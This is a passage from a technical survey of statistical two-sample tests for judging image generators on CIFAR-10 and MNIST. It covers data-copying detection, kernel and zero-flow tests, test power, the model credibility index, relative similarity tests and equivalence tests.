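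Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend testing the generated sample twice, against the training images and against held-out ones. If it matches the training images much better than the held-out ones, the generator has probably overfitted. Among generators with equally small test statistics on both, they prefer the one with the fewest parameters.

Copied images can strongly affect the nearest-neighbour version of the test. If a generator reproduces every training image exactly once and the test compares the two sets, each image's nearest neighbour is its twin in the other set, so the classifier's accuracy is 0%. Only a two-sided test would reject this generator, as it did Stone's toy model.

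In practice, a model is unlikely to copy everything exactly. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, therefore measure how far each generated image and each held-out image lies from the nearest training image, and suspect copying if the generated images are systematically closer. The test's weakness is that it pools all the images. Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, constructed a model that memorises some examples and fits the rest badly. Its bad samples lie far from the training data and offset the copies, so the test misses the copying.

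A model can also fail the test of Meehan and colleagues without copying. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, drew data from a ten-dimensional normal distribution and compared them with samples from a model that draws from a narrower normal distribution and never sees the training set. The model's samples cluster near the centre, so they lie closer to real points, whether or not those points are in the training set. The test gave a score of −9.8, where anything below about −1.6 counts as copying at the 0.05 level.

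Majhi and Bagchi propose a permutation test that keeps the generated sample fixed and instead shuffles the "training" and "held-out" labels on the real images. A model that has not memorised anything should not systematically favour particular training images over held-out images from the same source. The false-alarm guarantee is exact if the held-out images are a random split. For the narrow model, the p-value was 0.91.

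They also trained small diffusion models on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and drew 500 images from each model. Their recommended statistic uses only near-duplicates, meaning generated images much closer to a real image than real images normally are to each other. With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005.

| Training images | Copies among 500 samples | p-value |
|---|---|---|
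| 100 | 483 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 401 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 103 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0.66 |

Restricting the statistic to near-duplicates made the test more sensitive. When Majhi and Bagchi planted 10 copies among 500 samples, it rejected in every repetition, while a test based on the share of samples whose nearest real image is a training image needed about 50 copies. The simpler test also rejected 7 of 24 generators that copied essentially nothing. Overfitted models do produce samples closer to their training images than to other real images, so those rejections were not false alarms, but they were not evidence of copying.

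Measuring closeness in pixels misses copies that reproduce a picture's layout without matching it pixel by pixel. Majhi and Bagchi took 1,826 images that Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, produced from captions known to trigger memorised pictures. Only 39 were copies at the pixel level. To find the other copies, they used an encoder trained for copy detection. But an image generated from a picture's caption resembles the picture even if the model has not memorised it, so when they compared each picture's similarity score with the scores of random pictures, the test wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 pictures that the model had not memorised.

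They fixed this by requiring each suspect picture's score to stand out from the scores of non-memorised pictures, each compared with images generated from its own caption. With the expected share of false discoveries held to 5%, this version identified 36 of the 61 pictures known to be memorised.

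## Recent CIFAR-10 generators and tests that fail to reject

The classifiers that Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained on raw pixels separated every GAN's images from real photographs almost perfectly. Newer generators are much harder to tell from real data. In *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 real CIFAR-10 photographs with 1,000 images from each of four generators and repeated the comparison many times at the 0.05 level. A basic classifier test rejected the generators in 6% to 13% of trials, compared with about 4% when both samples were real photographs. Their new test rejected the generators in 32% to 60% of trials, but in fewer than half for three of the four generators.

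Wang and colleagues tested four generators. ScoreSDE (2020) is a diffusion model, and StyleGAN-XL (2022) is a GAN. Rectified Flow (2022) learns a velocity at every point in image space and follows it in many small steps to turn random noise into an image. MeanFlow (2025) does this in a single step. They generated 10,000 images with the published version of each model, matching the size of CIFAR-10's test set, and then drew samples of 1,000 images from both the generated set and the test set. Tests that involve training used 500 images from each sample for training and the other 500 for testing, with ten training runs and 100 trials after each. The other tests used all 1,000 images from each sample in each of 100 trials.

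### Deep kernels

One of the tests they ran uses a deep kernel, which *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* introduced in 2020. An ordinary Gaussian kernel treats all regions of the data in the same way. That is a handicap when, for example, the data form nine clusters and the two distributions differ in how each cluster is tilted. A deep kernel can measure similarity differently in each region, because it passes the data through a neural network φ first:

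k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y)

Here κ is a Gaussian kernel on the network's features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw data, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. Two images are similar under this kernel only if their pixels are fairly close, and more so if their features are close too. The ε term keeps the kernel characteristic even if the network learns poor features. Training adjusts the network, both bandwidths and ε to maximise the ratio of the squared MMD to its standard deviation, as Sutherland and colleagues did when adjusting pixel weights.

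The classifier test is almost a special case of the MMD test. With a kernel that equals 1/4 when the classifier labels both images "real" and 0 otherwise, the MMD is exactly the gap between the classifier's accuracy and one half. This kernel ignores the classifier's confidence, so a borderline image counts as much as an obvious one. Comparing the classifier's average raw output on the two samples keeps that information. Over four benchmark problems, average power was 55% for the test based on accuracy, 66% for the one based on raw output and 76% for a deep kernel trained for power.

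### Combining kernels without splitting the data

Learning a kernel takes half the data, which is then unavailable for the test. MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE instead use a fixed collection of simple kernels, mostly a few formulas at different bandwidths, so they can test on every image.

MMDAgg runs an MMD test with each kernel and rejects if any of these tests rejects at a stricter level, which offsets the extra false alarms from trying many kernels. It uses resampled data to set that level. Dividing 0.05 by the number of kernels would also control false alarms, but it would be stricter than necessary because kernels with similar bandwidths tend to reject together.

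MMD-FUSE rescales the kernels' statistics and combines them with a soft maximum, which is close to the largest value but also rises when several are large. It then recomputes the result for each shuffle of the labels. This is the earlier remedy of repeating the kernel search for every shuffle, but it is quick here because there is no network to retrain. However, neither method can detect a difference that every kernel in its collection measures badly.

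### How the zero-flow test works

Models such as Rectified Flow normally turn random noise into images. Wang and colleagues instead consider a flow from real photographs to generated ones. If the two distributions are the same, the flow must cancel in a particular way, and the test checks for this cancellation.

1. Draw a real image X and a generated image Y independently, and blend them: Z = (1 − t)X + tY, where the time t runs from 0 to 1.
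2. Define the velocity at a point z and time t as the average of Y − X over all the pairs whose blend is at z at that time.
3. Suppose the two distributions are equal. Then drawing the pair the other way round is equally likely. Swapping X and Y reverses Y − X, and it turns the blend at time t into the blend at time 1 − t.
4. The velocity at time t is therefore the exact opposite of the velocity at the same point at time 1 − t. At t = 1/2 the two times coincide, so the velocity there must be zero.

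In the earlier four-point example, with real points at 0 and 1 and generated points at 2 and 3, the halfway blends are at 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 2, and the average displacement is 2 at each place. If the generated points were also 0 and 1, the average displacement would be 0 at each place, because the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) would both blend to 0.5 with displacements of 1 and −1, and the other two pairs would not move.

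A zero velocity at the halfway time proves that the distributions are equal only if they also meet a technical condition. Wang and colleagues removed this condition by using all times and multiplying the velocity by the density of blends, which gives the flux, the rate at which probability flows past a point. They proved that the distributions are equal if and only if the fluxes at t and 1 − t cancel at every time. The gap between the density of blends at time t and the density at time 1 − t can change only through the sum of the two fluxes, so if that sum is always zero, the gap never changes. The gap is zero at t = 1/2, where the two densities are the same, so it is also zero at t = 0, where they are the densities of the real and generated images.

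The test uses a small trained neural network as its witness function. The network takes a blended image and a time and returns a direction. The score for a real image X and a generated image Y is, up to a constant factor, the dot product of Y − X with the sum of the network's outputs at times t and 1 − t. A positive score means that the network's output points roughly from the real image to the generated one. Swapping X and Y reverses Y − X but leaves the sum unchanged, so the score changes sign. If the two distributions are equal, the expected score is therefore zero, whatever the network has learned.

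The network trains on half the data, either by predicting Y − X or by maximising the ratio of the mean score to its standard deviation. The test then computes the mean score on the other half and compares it with 200 means recomputed after randomly flipping the signs of the scores. This controls false alarms in the same way as shuffling labels, and the network needs to process the held-out images only once. With m held-out pairs and a true mean-to-standard-deviation ratio r, the power at the 0.05 level is approximately Φ(r√m − 1.645).

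### Power against the four generators

The table shows how often each test rejected. The AutoML test uses automated software to choose and fit a predictor that separates the samples. The last column gives the rejection rate when both samples were real photographs.

| Test | ScoreSDE | Rectified Flow | MeanFlow | StyleGAN-XL | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-flow, trained for power | 32.3% | 40.3% | 59.6% | 36.3% | 5.2% |
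| Zero-flow, trained by prediction | 10.0% | 16.6% | 35.0% | 23.2% | 5.1% |
| MMD-FUSE | 17.0% | 27.0% | 79.0% | 18.0% | 6.0% |
| MMDAgg | 15.0% | 15.0% | 75.0% | 22.0% | 5.0% |
| Deep kernel | 9.1% | 8.2% | 28.1% | 14.7% | 4.8% |
| AutoML | 11.4% | 9.1% | 16.1% | 26.8% | 5.7% |
| Classifier, raw output | 8.0% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Classifier, accuracy | 6.9% | 5.7% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 3.7% |

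The zero-flow test trained for power did best on three generators, but its lead is less certain than it appears in the table. The stronger tests have standard errors of 3 to 6 percentage points, and the zero-flow test beat MMD-FUSE on ScoreSDE and Rectified Flow by about two standard errors. Wang and colleagues also tuned their own test on a validation set as large as the training set, but ran the competing tests with existing settings.

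On MeanFlow, the two tests that combine kernels did clearly better than the zero-flow test. They had twice as many test images, and a one-step generator may leave broad faults that simple kernels can measure, but the experiment does not establish why they did better. Nobody could have known in advance which test would be best for which generator, and running all eight and reporting the smallest p-value would bring back the multiple-testing problem.

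By the formula of Lopez-Paz and Oquab, a power of 6.9% with 1,000 held-out images corresponds to a true accuracy of about 50.3%, so the classifier learned almost nothing from its 1,000 training images. In the experiments of Stein and colleagues, people were right about 56% of the time on the two most convincing CIFAR-10 generators, which may not be the ones tested here. A classifier with that accuracy would reject 99% of the time with the same number of held-out images. People have seen many photographs before the experiment, whereas these classifiers are trained from scratch on raw pixels.

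The FID gives a different ranking. Computed from 10,000 generated images, it was 6.29 for StyleGAN-XL, 6.48 for ScoreSDE, 7.38 for Rectified Flow and 7.48 for MeanFlow. StyleGAN-XL has the best FID, yet all eight tests rejected it more often than they rejected ScoreSDE. The gap is only 4 points for the zero-flow test, well within the noise, and 1 point for MMD-FUSE. The agreement of all eight tests is more persuasive, though they were all run on the same two sets of generated images. The result also fits the earlier finding that GANs often had better FIDs than diffusion models whose images people found more convincing.

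### Two collections of real photographs

The same tests easily distinguished two sets of real photographs, the CIFAR-10 test set and CIFAR-10.1. Researchers had spent years tuning image classifiers against the CIFAR-10 test set, so another team collected CIFAR-10.1 by trying to reproduce the original procedure. Classifiers scored lower on the new images. One explanation was that the new photographs were subtly different, but the collectors ran what was essentially a classifier two-sample test, and it did not reject.

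Stronger tests later rejected the null hypothesis. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, the deep kernel test rejected in 74% of trials and the test based on classifier accuracy in 45%. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison, the zero-flow test rejected in more than 99% of trials, MMD-FUSE in 94%, MMDAgg in 86%, the deep kernel test in 83% and the classifier accuracy test in 40%.

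The 99% power against CIFAR-10.1 and the 32% against ScoreSDE are not directly comparable, because the sample sizes differed. The CIFAR-10.1 comparison used 1,000 images a side for training and 1,021 for testing, while the generator comparison used 500 and 500. The power formula allows a rough adjustment. With 1,021 test pairs and an equally good network, the power against ScoreSDE would rise to about 52%. With 500 test pairs, the power against CIFAR-10.1 would fall to about 90%, and further if the network were trained on only 500 images. CIFAR-10.1's recollected photographs are probably easier to detect than ScoreSDE's images, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

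CIFAR-10.1 contains only 2,021 images, so every trial used all of them. The high rejection rate shows that this particular collection differs from CIFAR-10, but it is weaker evidence of what collecting the data again would give.

ImageNet and its recollected version, ImageNetV2, were harder to separate. With 2,000 images a side, the zero-flow test rejected in 64% of trials, the deep kernel in 11%, and the classifier in 6%, no better than chance. The zero-flow network has only 5,763 parameters, compared with more than 700,000 for the deep kernel, so a small network might suit small samples better. To check, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the deep kernel around a version of their small network. Its power fell to 7%, while the classifier's rose only to 10%.

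### Path-based tests

Two related tests appeared in October 2026. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (English, Lai and colleagues, 2026) connects each data set to the same random noise and trains one network per data set to remove the noise. If the distributions are equal, the two ideal networks are identical. The test scores each held-out image by how much better one network restores it than the other, then uses a permutation test to compare the two samples' average scores. The scores also show which images contribute most to a rejection. In one experiment, the first sample contained only handwritten 3s, while a tenth of the images in the second were 8s. With 200 training and 200 test images per sample, the best version of the test rejected in 67% of trials, against 42% for the strongest existing test. None of the benchmarks used a generator's output.

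The test in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) requires no training, so every image goes into the test. It blends every real point with every generated point, adds noise, and compares the distribution of the blends at time t with that at time 1 − t. The paper's digit experiment resembles the generator that never draws a 4. One sample of 200 digits came from all ten classes, and the other from a pool with some digits missing. With five digits missing, the new test, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE all rejected in every trial. With only the 8s missing, the new test rejected in 12% of trials, MMD-FUSE in 10% and MMDAgg in 9%.

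As with the missing 4s, counting each digit would have caught the missing 8s almost every time. The tests used no labels, only 49 brightness values per image, and had to detect the absence of 8s among all the other ways digits vary.

### Why power falls with dimension

That difficulty grows with the number of values per image. Suppose two normal distributions have a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension and differ only by a shift of 1 in the first. The average squared distance between a point from one and a point from the other is then 1 larger than the average between two points from the same distribution. In one dimension, squared distances within a sample average 2, with a standard deviation of about 3. In 100 dimensions they average 200, with a standard deviation of 28, and in 10,000 dimensions they average 20,000, with a standard deviation of 283, but the shift still adds only 1.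 A test based on these distances needs a sample that grows roughly as the square root of the dimension, so it needs about ten times as many points in 10,000 dimensions as in 100.

Ramdas and colleagues studied in 2015 how kernel and distance-based tests lose power as the dimension grows. They pointed out that a fair comparison across dimensions has to keep the size of the difference fixed, because the problem becomes easier if every added dimension brings a difference of its own. This is why the checkerboard patterns in early GAN images, which affected pixels all over the picture, were so easy to detect. A generator without such patterns leaves faults in fewer directions, and the remaining directions add only noise.

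Better tests can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. English, Fukumizu and Suzuki explain that the smallest difference any test can reliably detect shrinks as n^(−2s/(4s+d)), where n is the sample size, d is the dimension and s measures how smooth the difference is. With s = 2, halving the detectable difference takes about 5 times as much data in one dimension, 23 times as much in ten, and 134 million times as much in a hundred. These figures describe the worst case over all differences of that smoothness. Photographs occupy a small, structured part of the space of possible images, and a trained kernel or witness can exploit that structure with enough training data.

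### Unlimited generated images, limited real ones

A generator can produce any number of images, but the stock of real ones is usually fixed, which limits how much the extra generated images help. For a test that compares an average over n real images with an average over N generated ones, the variance of the difference is proportional to 1/n + 1/N. If the two samples start at equal size, generating more images can at most halve this variance, as doubling both samples would. With 1,000 of each, the sum is 0.002, and with 1,000 real images and an unlimited number of generated ones, it is 0.001.

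Xu and Reinert (2022), in *A Kernelised Stein Statistic for Assessing Implicit Generative Models*, built a test around this imbalance. It uses the generated images to learn about the model's distribution and then checks whether the real data fit. The check relies on Stein's identity. If q is the model's density and s(x) is the slope of log q at x, then for any well-behaved function f, the average of f′(x) + f(x)s(x) over draws from the model is zero. For a standard normal model, s(x) = −x, so choosing f(x) = x turns the expression into 1 − x², which has an average of zero because the variance is 1. Real data with a mean of zero and a variance of 1.5 would give an average of −0.5, revealing the mismatch. The test uses whichever function in a class defined by a kernel gives the largest average on the real data.

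Generators rarely provide their density, so Xu and Reinert estimate the slope from generated samples, one pixel at a time, given either all the other pixels or, in a simpler version, only their average. The simpler version cannot detect a difference that leaves every pixel's relation to that average unchanged. To find the range of values to expect from a perfect match, they draw many new samples from the generator, each the same size as the real sample.

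They tried the test on CIFAR-10 with 800 generated and 200 real images, shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The two versions of the test rejected DCGAN in 68% and 74% of trials, compared with 48% for MMDAgg. They rejected an early relative of today's diffusion models in 73% and 81% of trials, compared with 57% for MMDAgg. Real held-out photographs were rejected in at most 6% of trials. Both generators are much older and weaker than those in the 2026 experiment.

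Xu and Reinert also tested CIFAR-10.1 with MMDAgg, which rejected in 83% of trials. That is close to the 86% that Wang and colleagues found for the same test with 2,021 images in each sample, although Xu and Reinert's samples were several times smaller. One likely reason is that Xu and Reinert used 8-by-8 colour images, which have 192 numbers each, whereas Wang and colleagues enlarged every image to 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. Shrinking the images discards fine detail, but the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 seems to remain.

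Xu and Reinert warn that standard MMD tests can raise too many false alarms when the two samples differ greatly in size. Whether this happens depends on how the test sets its threshold. Setting it by shuffling the sample labels controls false alarms for samples of any size.

### What "not rejected at n = 1,000" means

All four generators differ from CIFAR-10, because no valid test would reject them in 32% to 60% of repeated trials if their images followed the same distribution as the photographs. But a single run of the zero-flow test would probably not reject ScoreSDE.

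Passing a test is stronger evidence that a generator is perfect when the test has more power. Suppose a generator is equally likely to be perfect or as flawed as ScoreSDE. If it passes the classifier test, the probability that it is perfect rises from 50% to only 51%, because the test passes a generator that flawed almost as often as a perfect one. A pass on the zero-flow test raises the probability to 58%. If the alternative were a generator as flawed as MeanFlow, a pass on MMD-FUSE would raise it to 82%. The p-value does not show the test's power, so a report of a pass needs to state the power too. A researcher can estimate the power by running the same test, with the same sample sizes, on a generator with known faults.

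A generator that passes a test is not necessarily better than one that fails. Given the powers in the table and independent samples, the zero-flow test would reject exactly one of ScoreSDE and StyleGAN-XL in about 45% of experiments, and in nearly half of those it would reject ScoreSDE.

Wang and colleagues chose to use 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs at a time, to compare the tests where none was certain to reject. By the power formula, the zero-flow test would need about 2,200 held-out pairs to reject ScoreSDE 80% of the time. With 5,000 pairs it would reject about 98% of the time, even if the network were no better than before. "Not rejected at n = 1,000" therefore means that a particular test did not find a difference with that many images at a stated level. Claiming that a generator is close to the data requires an equivalence test, which tries to reject the hypothesis that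 the difference exceeds a stated margin.

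## Choosing between models that all fail the test

A test on 1,000 images may miss a real difference, but with many more images every generator fails. Yamada, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Post Selection Inference with Incomplete Maximum Mean Discrepancy Estimator*, trained seven GANs on CIFAR-10 and compared 5,000 images from each with 5,000 real photographs. They used an MMD test on 512 features per image, taken from a network trained on other photographs, and it rejected all seven GANs.

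To check that the test did not reject everything, Yamada and colleagues replaced the GAN with an "oracle" that returned real CIFAR-10 photographs and compared these with other real photographs. Over 1,000 runs the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should when the null hypothesis is true. The seven rejections were therefore correct, but they don't help anyone choose among the seven GANs. The MMD estimates ranked DFM first and DCGAN second, but Yamada and colleagues found the differences between the GANs hard to make out.

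### Why large samples reject every model

George Box wrote in 1976 that all models are wrong but some are useful. Lindsay and Liu (2009), in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*, take the first half of that remark literally and conclude that any model's failure becomes obvious at some sample size. They quote Joseph Berkson, who observed in 1938 that a normal curve fitted to some 200,000 real measurements of any quantity would give a tiny p-value, and argued that a large test whose result is known in advance is "no test at all".

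A neural network generator with a limited number of weights, trained on a limited number of images, will almost certainly differ a little from the true distribution, so a consistent test will reject it once the samples are large enough.

The classifier test shows how quickly this happens. With n held-out images, it rejects at the 0.05 level when the measured accuracy exceeds 50% by more than 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.8225/√n. Measured accuracy falls above the true accuracy about half the time, so if the true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the test rejects about half the time at n = (0.8225/ε)².

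| True accuracy of the classifier | Held-out images for a 50% chance of rejection |
|---|---|
| 60% | 68 |
| 55% | 271 |
| 52% | 1,691 |
| 51% | 6,765 |
| 50.1% | 676,506 |

A generator that a classifier can barely detect, with 51% accuracy, is much better than one it detects with 60% accuracy. But with 100,000 held-out images, the test would reject both almost every time, with p-values close to zero.

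### The sample size at which a model fails half the time

The right-hand column of the table can serve as a measure of fit. It gives the sample size at which a test at the 0.05 level rejects the model 50% of the time, which Lindsay and Liu call the model credibility index. A larger index means a better model, and a perfect model has an infinite index. The index does not depend on how many data points the analyst collected.

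They illustrate the index with the blood pressures of 1,239 women. On a plot, the readings followed a normal curve closely except in the tails, and Lindsay and Liu think many statisticians would happily use a normal model for them. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test nevertheless rejected the normal curve, with a p-value of 0.0016. They then repeatedly drew smaller samples from the 1,239 readings and tested each one. With 100 readings, the test rejected 13% of the time, so samples of that size look much like draws from a normal distribution. With 315, it rejected in 499 of 1,000 repetitions. The index, which is the sample size at which the test rejects half the time, is therefore about 315.

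The index depends on the test. For the same readings, it was 220 with the Shapiro–Wilk test and 240 with a chi-squared test. It is inversely proportional to the square of the distance that the test measures, so doubling the distance cuts the index to a quarter. Lindsay and Liu therefore recommend choosing a test that is sensitive to the failures that matter. As an example of what can go wrong otherwise, they show that the heights of 2,603 women passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test when recorded to a tenth of a centimetre, but failed with a p-value of 0.000 after rounding to whole centimetres.

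The rejection rates that Wang and colleagues reported for the recent CIFAR-10 generators are enough to estimate an index. By the power formula for their zero-flow test, that test would reject ScoreSDE half the time with about 960 held-out pairs of images, StyleGAN-XL with 810, Rectified Flow with 690 and MeanFlow with 380. The first three are too close to rank, given the noise in the rejection rates. With the classifier's accuracy as the statistic, the index for ScoreSDE would be roughly 50,000 pairs, though this figure is very uncertain because it comes from a rejection rate barely above the false-alarm rate. The choice of test therefore affects the index far more than the choice among these three generators.

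Estimating an index takes many more data points than the index itself. Lindsay and Liu drew 1,000 points from a logistic distribution, which is like a normal distribution with heavier tails, and estimated the power of a normality test at its index of 485, the sample size where the true power is 50%. Resampling with replacement gave 66% on average, because repeated points make the data look less normal. Resampling without replacement gave the right average, but individual estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. They advise caution when the full data set is less than about ten times the index. By that guideline, CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs are enough to estimate an index of up to about 1,000.

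A two-sample test also gives a larger index than a test against a known formula, because both samples are noisy. When Lindsay and Liu compared logistic samples with normal samples, the index was about 2,650, but it was 485 for a test that used the exact normal curve. Indices are therefore comparable only between models tested in the same way.

### Which of two models is closer

A relative test asks which of two models is closer to the reference data, and doesn't require either to be exact. Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity for Model Selection in Generative Models*, built one from the MMD. Let D_A be the estimated squared MMD between the reference sample and model A's output, and D_B the same for model B. The null hypothesis is that A is at least as close to the reference distribution as B, and the p-value is

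p = Φ(−(D_A − D_B) / √(V_A + V_B − 2C))

where V_A and V_B are the variances of the two estimates, C is their covariance, and Φ is the normal probability used earlier. A small p-value is evidence that B is closer. The formula relies on the normal approximation for the MMD estimate, which holds only when the two distributions differ. The test therefore assumes that both models are wrong, which for neural networks is a safe assumption, and it needs no shuffling.

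The estimates D_A and D_B covary because they use the same reference sample. If that sample happens to contain too many slanted 1s, for example, both estimates are affected. Much of this shared error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.004, their correlation is 0.8, and D_A exceeds D_B by 0.005. The difference then has a standard deviation of 0.0025, and the one-sided p-value is 0.024.

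An analyst could avoid the correlation by using a different half of the reference sample for each model. The difference would then have a standard deviation of at least 0.0057, and the same gap would give a p-value of 0.19 or more. *Fast Non-Parametric Tests of Relative Dependency and Similarity* (Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2016) proved that keeping the whole sample and accounting for the correlation is always more powerful than splitting.

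The test was checked on pairs of models where the better one was known. The models were variational autoencoders, which have an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that turns such a list back into an image. Feeding random numbers to the decoder generates new images. One autoencoder was trained on 1,500 MNIST digits, and the number of training digits for the other was varied. As expected, the test selected whichever model was trained on more digits. The result was the same with photographs of a face.

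They then compared five autoencoder designs with a reference design. The test preferred the reference to the two designs with fewer hidden units, but preferred the other three to the reference. In all five comparisons, the preferred model also had the higher bound on the likelihood of held-out digits. In four of the five, its encoder also gave better features for classifying digits. In the fifth, the accuracies were 94.2% and 94.5%, a difference within the error.

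Bounliphone and colleagues also trained 48 moment-matching networks, which learn by lowering the MMD, and tested models with a given design feature against models without it. The table counts the outcomes and gives each group's average estimated log-likelihood of test digits. Dropout switches off random units during training.

| Design choice, A or B | Test preferred A | Test preferred B | Inconclusive | Log-likelihood, A | Log-likelihood, B |
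|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout or none | 199 | 360 | 17 | −9 | 77 |
| More or fewer generator layers | 105 | 393 | 14 | −74 | 250 |
| More or fewer units per layer | 450 | 113 | 13 | 125 | −57 |
| More or fewer autoencoder layers | 231 | 324 | 21 | 42 | 26 |

The test and the likelihood agree on the first three choices. They disagree on the fourth, but the likelihoods have error bars of 44 and 56, so they cannot show which model is better. The counts overstate the evidence because each network appears in many comparisons.

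Only 3% of the comparisons were inconclusive. Two models are never exactly equally far from the data, so a relative test with enough images will reject almost every time, just as an ordinary test does. But a rejection in a relative test also shows which model is closer. The estimated distances are still needed to judge whether the gap is large enough to matter.

### Finding where one model beats the other

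One model is rarely better at everything. A digit generator might draw better 3s than its rival and worse 6s, and a single distance averages over both. *Informative Features for Model Comparison* (Jitkrittum, Sangkloy and colleagues, 2018) introduces a relative test that compares models at chosen points, called test locations, which are images in the digit example. At each location, the test evaluates the witness function between each model and the reference data, then averages the squared values over all locations. The model with the smaller average fits better around those locations. The test's computing time grows in proportion to the sample size, while the MMD's grows with the square of the sample size.

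An experimenter can choose the locations to suit a question, for example using smiling faces to find out which generator handles smiles better. Alternatively, the program can use a fifth of the data to pick the locations that give the test the most power, then run the test on the rest.

The first experiment used real photographs with a known answer. The first "model" produced aeroplanes and cats, while the second "model" and the reference data both consisted of cars and cats. The method scored 3,000 other photographs as possible locations for comparing the models. The 15 highest-scoring photographs were all of cars, and cats scored near zero because both models produced them equally well.

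They then trained one GAN on smiling celebrity faces and another on non-smiling ones. The reference was real non-smiling faces, so a correct test should find the second GAN closer. With 2,000 images per sample and a significance level of 0.01, the new test did so in 57% of trials with 10 locations, 97% with 20 and 100% with 40. The relative MMD test did so in every trial, as did a version with the kernel of the Kernel Inception Distance, but the new test was faster.

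The experiment also shows why comparing two FIDs is not enough. When both samples came from the same GAN, the second had the lower FID in 53% of trials, so choosing the lower score was close to choosing at random. The relative tests, which have a threshold, never found a significant difference. With a half-smiling reference, none of them found the non-smiling GAN closer, and Jitkrittum and colleagues concluded that neither model was better. But they didn't test whether the smiling GAN was closer. Its FID was lower by 4.55, with an error of 0.82, so it may have been the better model.

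Test locations can also show what changes during training. Jitkrittum and colleagues compared one digit GAN after 15 and 17 passes through the data, using 40 real images of one digit at a time as locations. The later version was better around the 6s and worse around the 3s and 9s. There was no clear difference for the other digits. Both versions produced each digit about equally often, so the changes were in how the digits looked.

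The choice of locations can therefore change which model wins, and Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that the choice of kernel can do the same in the relative MMD test. The squared witness function also does not distinguish excess from shortage, so a model that produces far too many smiling faces can tie with one that produces none, although a developer would fix the two faults differently.

### Letting the data choose the direction

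Before running a relative test, the analyst has to decide whether to look for evidence that A is closer to the reference data or that B is. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Anchor-based Maximum Discrepancy for Relative Similarity Testing*, argue that this decision undermines any attempt to choose a good kernel. Which model is closer can depend on which Gaussian kernel is used, so an analyst who decides to look for evidence in favour of B and then searches for the most powerful kernel will tend to find one that favours B.

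Their test learns the direction and the kernel together. It first searches a family of deep kernels for the largest gap between the two distances in A's favour, then for the largest gap in B's favour, and keeps the direction and kernel that produce the larger gap. To limit overfitting, the search penalises kernels that produce a gap between two artificial samples with the same distribution, made by averaging images from A with images from B. The test then checks the chosen direction with the chosen kernel on fresh data.

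The main benchmarks used real images as A and generated images as B. The reference distribution was a mixture of the two, so the proportions determined which was closer. With CIFAR-10 images, the new test found the closer one in 31% of trials with 20 images per sample, 87% with 100 and 97% with 160. On MNIST it needed 340 images to reach 97%. The older tests did well when B was closer and, as expected, badly when A was closer, because they looked only for evidence in favour of B. An analyst could instead run an older test in both directions, each at half the significance level.

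The mixtures also avoid the difficulty that motivated the test, because kernels never disagree on them about which model is closer. If the reference is 70% A and 30% B, its MMD from A is 0.3 times the MMD between A and B, and its MMD from B is 0.7 times that MMD. A is therefore closer under every kernel that can tell the two apart. Two real generators can each be better at something different, as the digit GAN was at two stages of training. The method would then report which one is closer where the gap is largest, and that gap may not concern the quality the developer cares about.

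### Showing that a generator is close enough

A relative test can pick the better of two bad models, but showing that a generator is good enough takes an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the model and data distributions differ by at least a stated margin θ, rather than that they are equal. A false alarm means declaring a poor generator close to the data, and the significance level limits how often this happens. With a small sample, the test has low power and will usually fail to show closeness even when the generator is within the margin.

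Drug researchers have long used equivalence tests to show that a cheap drug works about as well as an expensive one. In *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, Liu and Gandy (2026) developed versions that compare whole distributions. For generators, they use the MMD as the distance and offer two ways to set the threshold.

The first way treats the estimated squared MMD as normally distributed. It subtracts θ² from the estimate, divides by the estimated standard deviation, and accepts equivalence if the result is below −1.645. The normal approximation is accurate when the true distance is large, but it fails near zero, where useful margins usually lie.

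The second way uses the triangle inequality. The true distance between generator and data is at most the distance between the two samples plus the distance from each sample to its own distribution. Liu and Gandy estimate how large the last two distances are likely to be by repeatedly reweighting the points in each sample at random. They set η to the 95th percentile of the sum of these two distances, and declare equivalence only if the measured MMD plus η is below θ. If the true distance is θ or more, they wrongly declare equivalence at most about 5% of the time in large samples.

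In an experiment with MNIST, the reference data were 1s and the generator produced 1s mixed with a varying share of 3s. With the normal threshold, the test declared equivalence too often when the true distance was at or beyond the margin. The resampling threshold kept these false alarms under control, and the test still declared mixtures with few 3s equivalent to the reference. In simpler experiments with normal distributions, which used a related distance instead of the MMD, the normal threshold gave more power but again led to too many false alarms near the margin, especially when the margin was small.

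The margin θ is hard to choose. Liu and Gandy propose the smallest margin at which a perfect generator would pass with a chosen probability, such as 80%. They calculate it by adding the 95th and 80th percentiles of the sampling error. In their MMD experiments this margin was larger than necessary, and a perfect generator passed nearly every time instead of 80% of the time. The margin also depends on the sample size rather than on how much error a user can tolerate. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the sample size, so a team with 100 times as many images as another would use a margin a tenth as large and mean something different by "equivalent".

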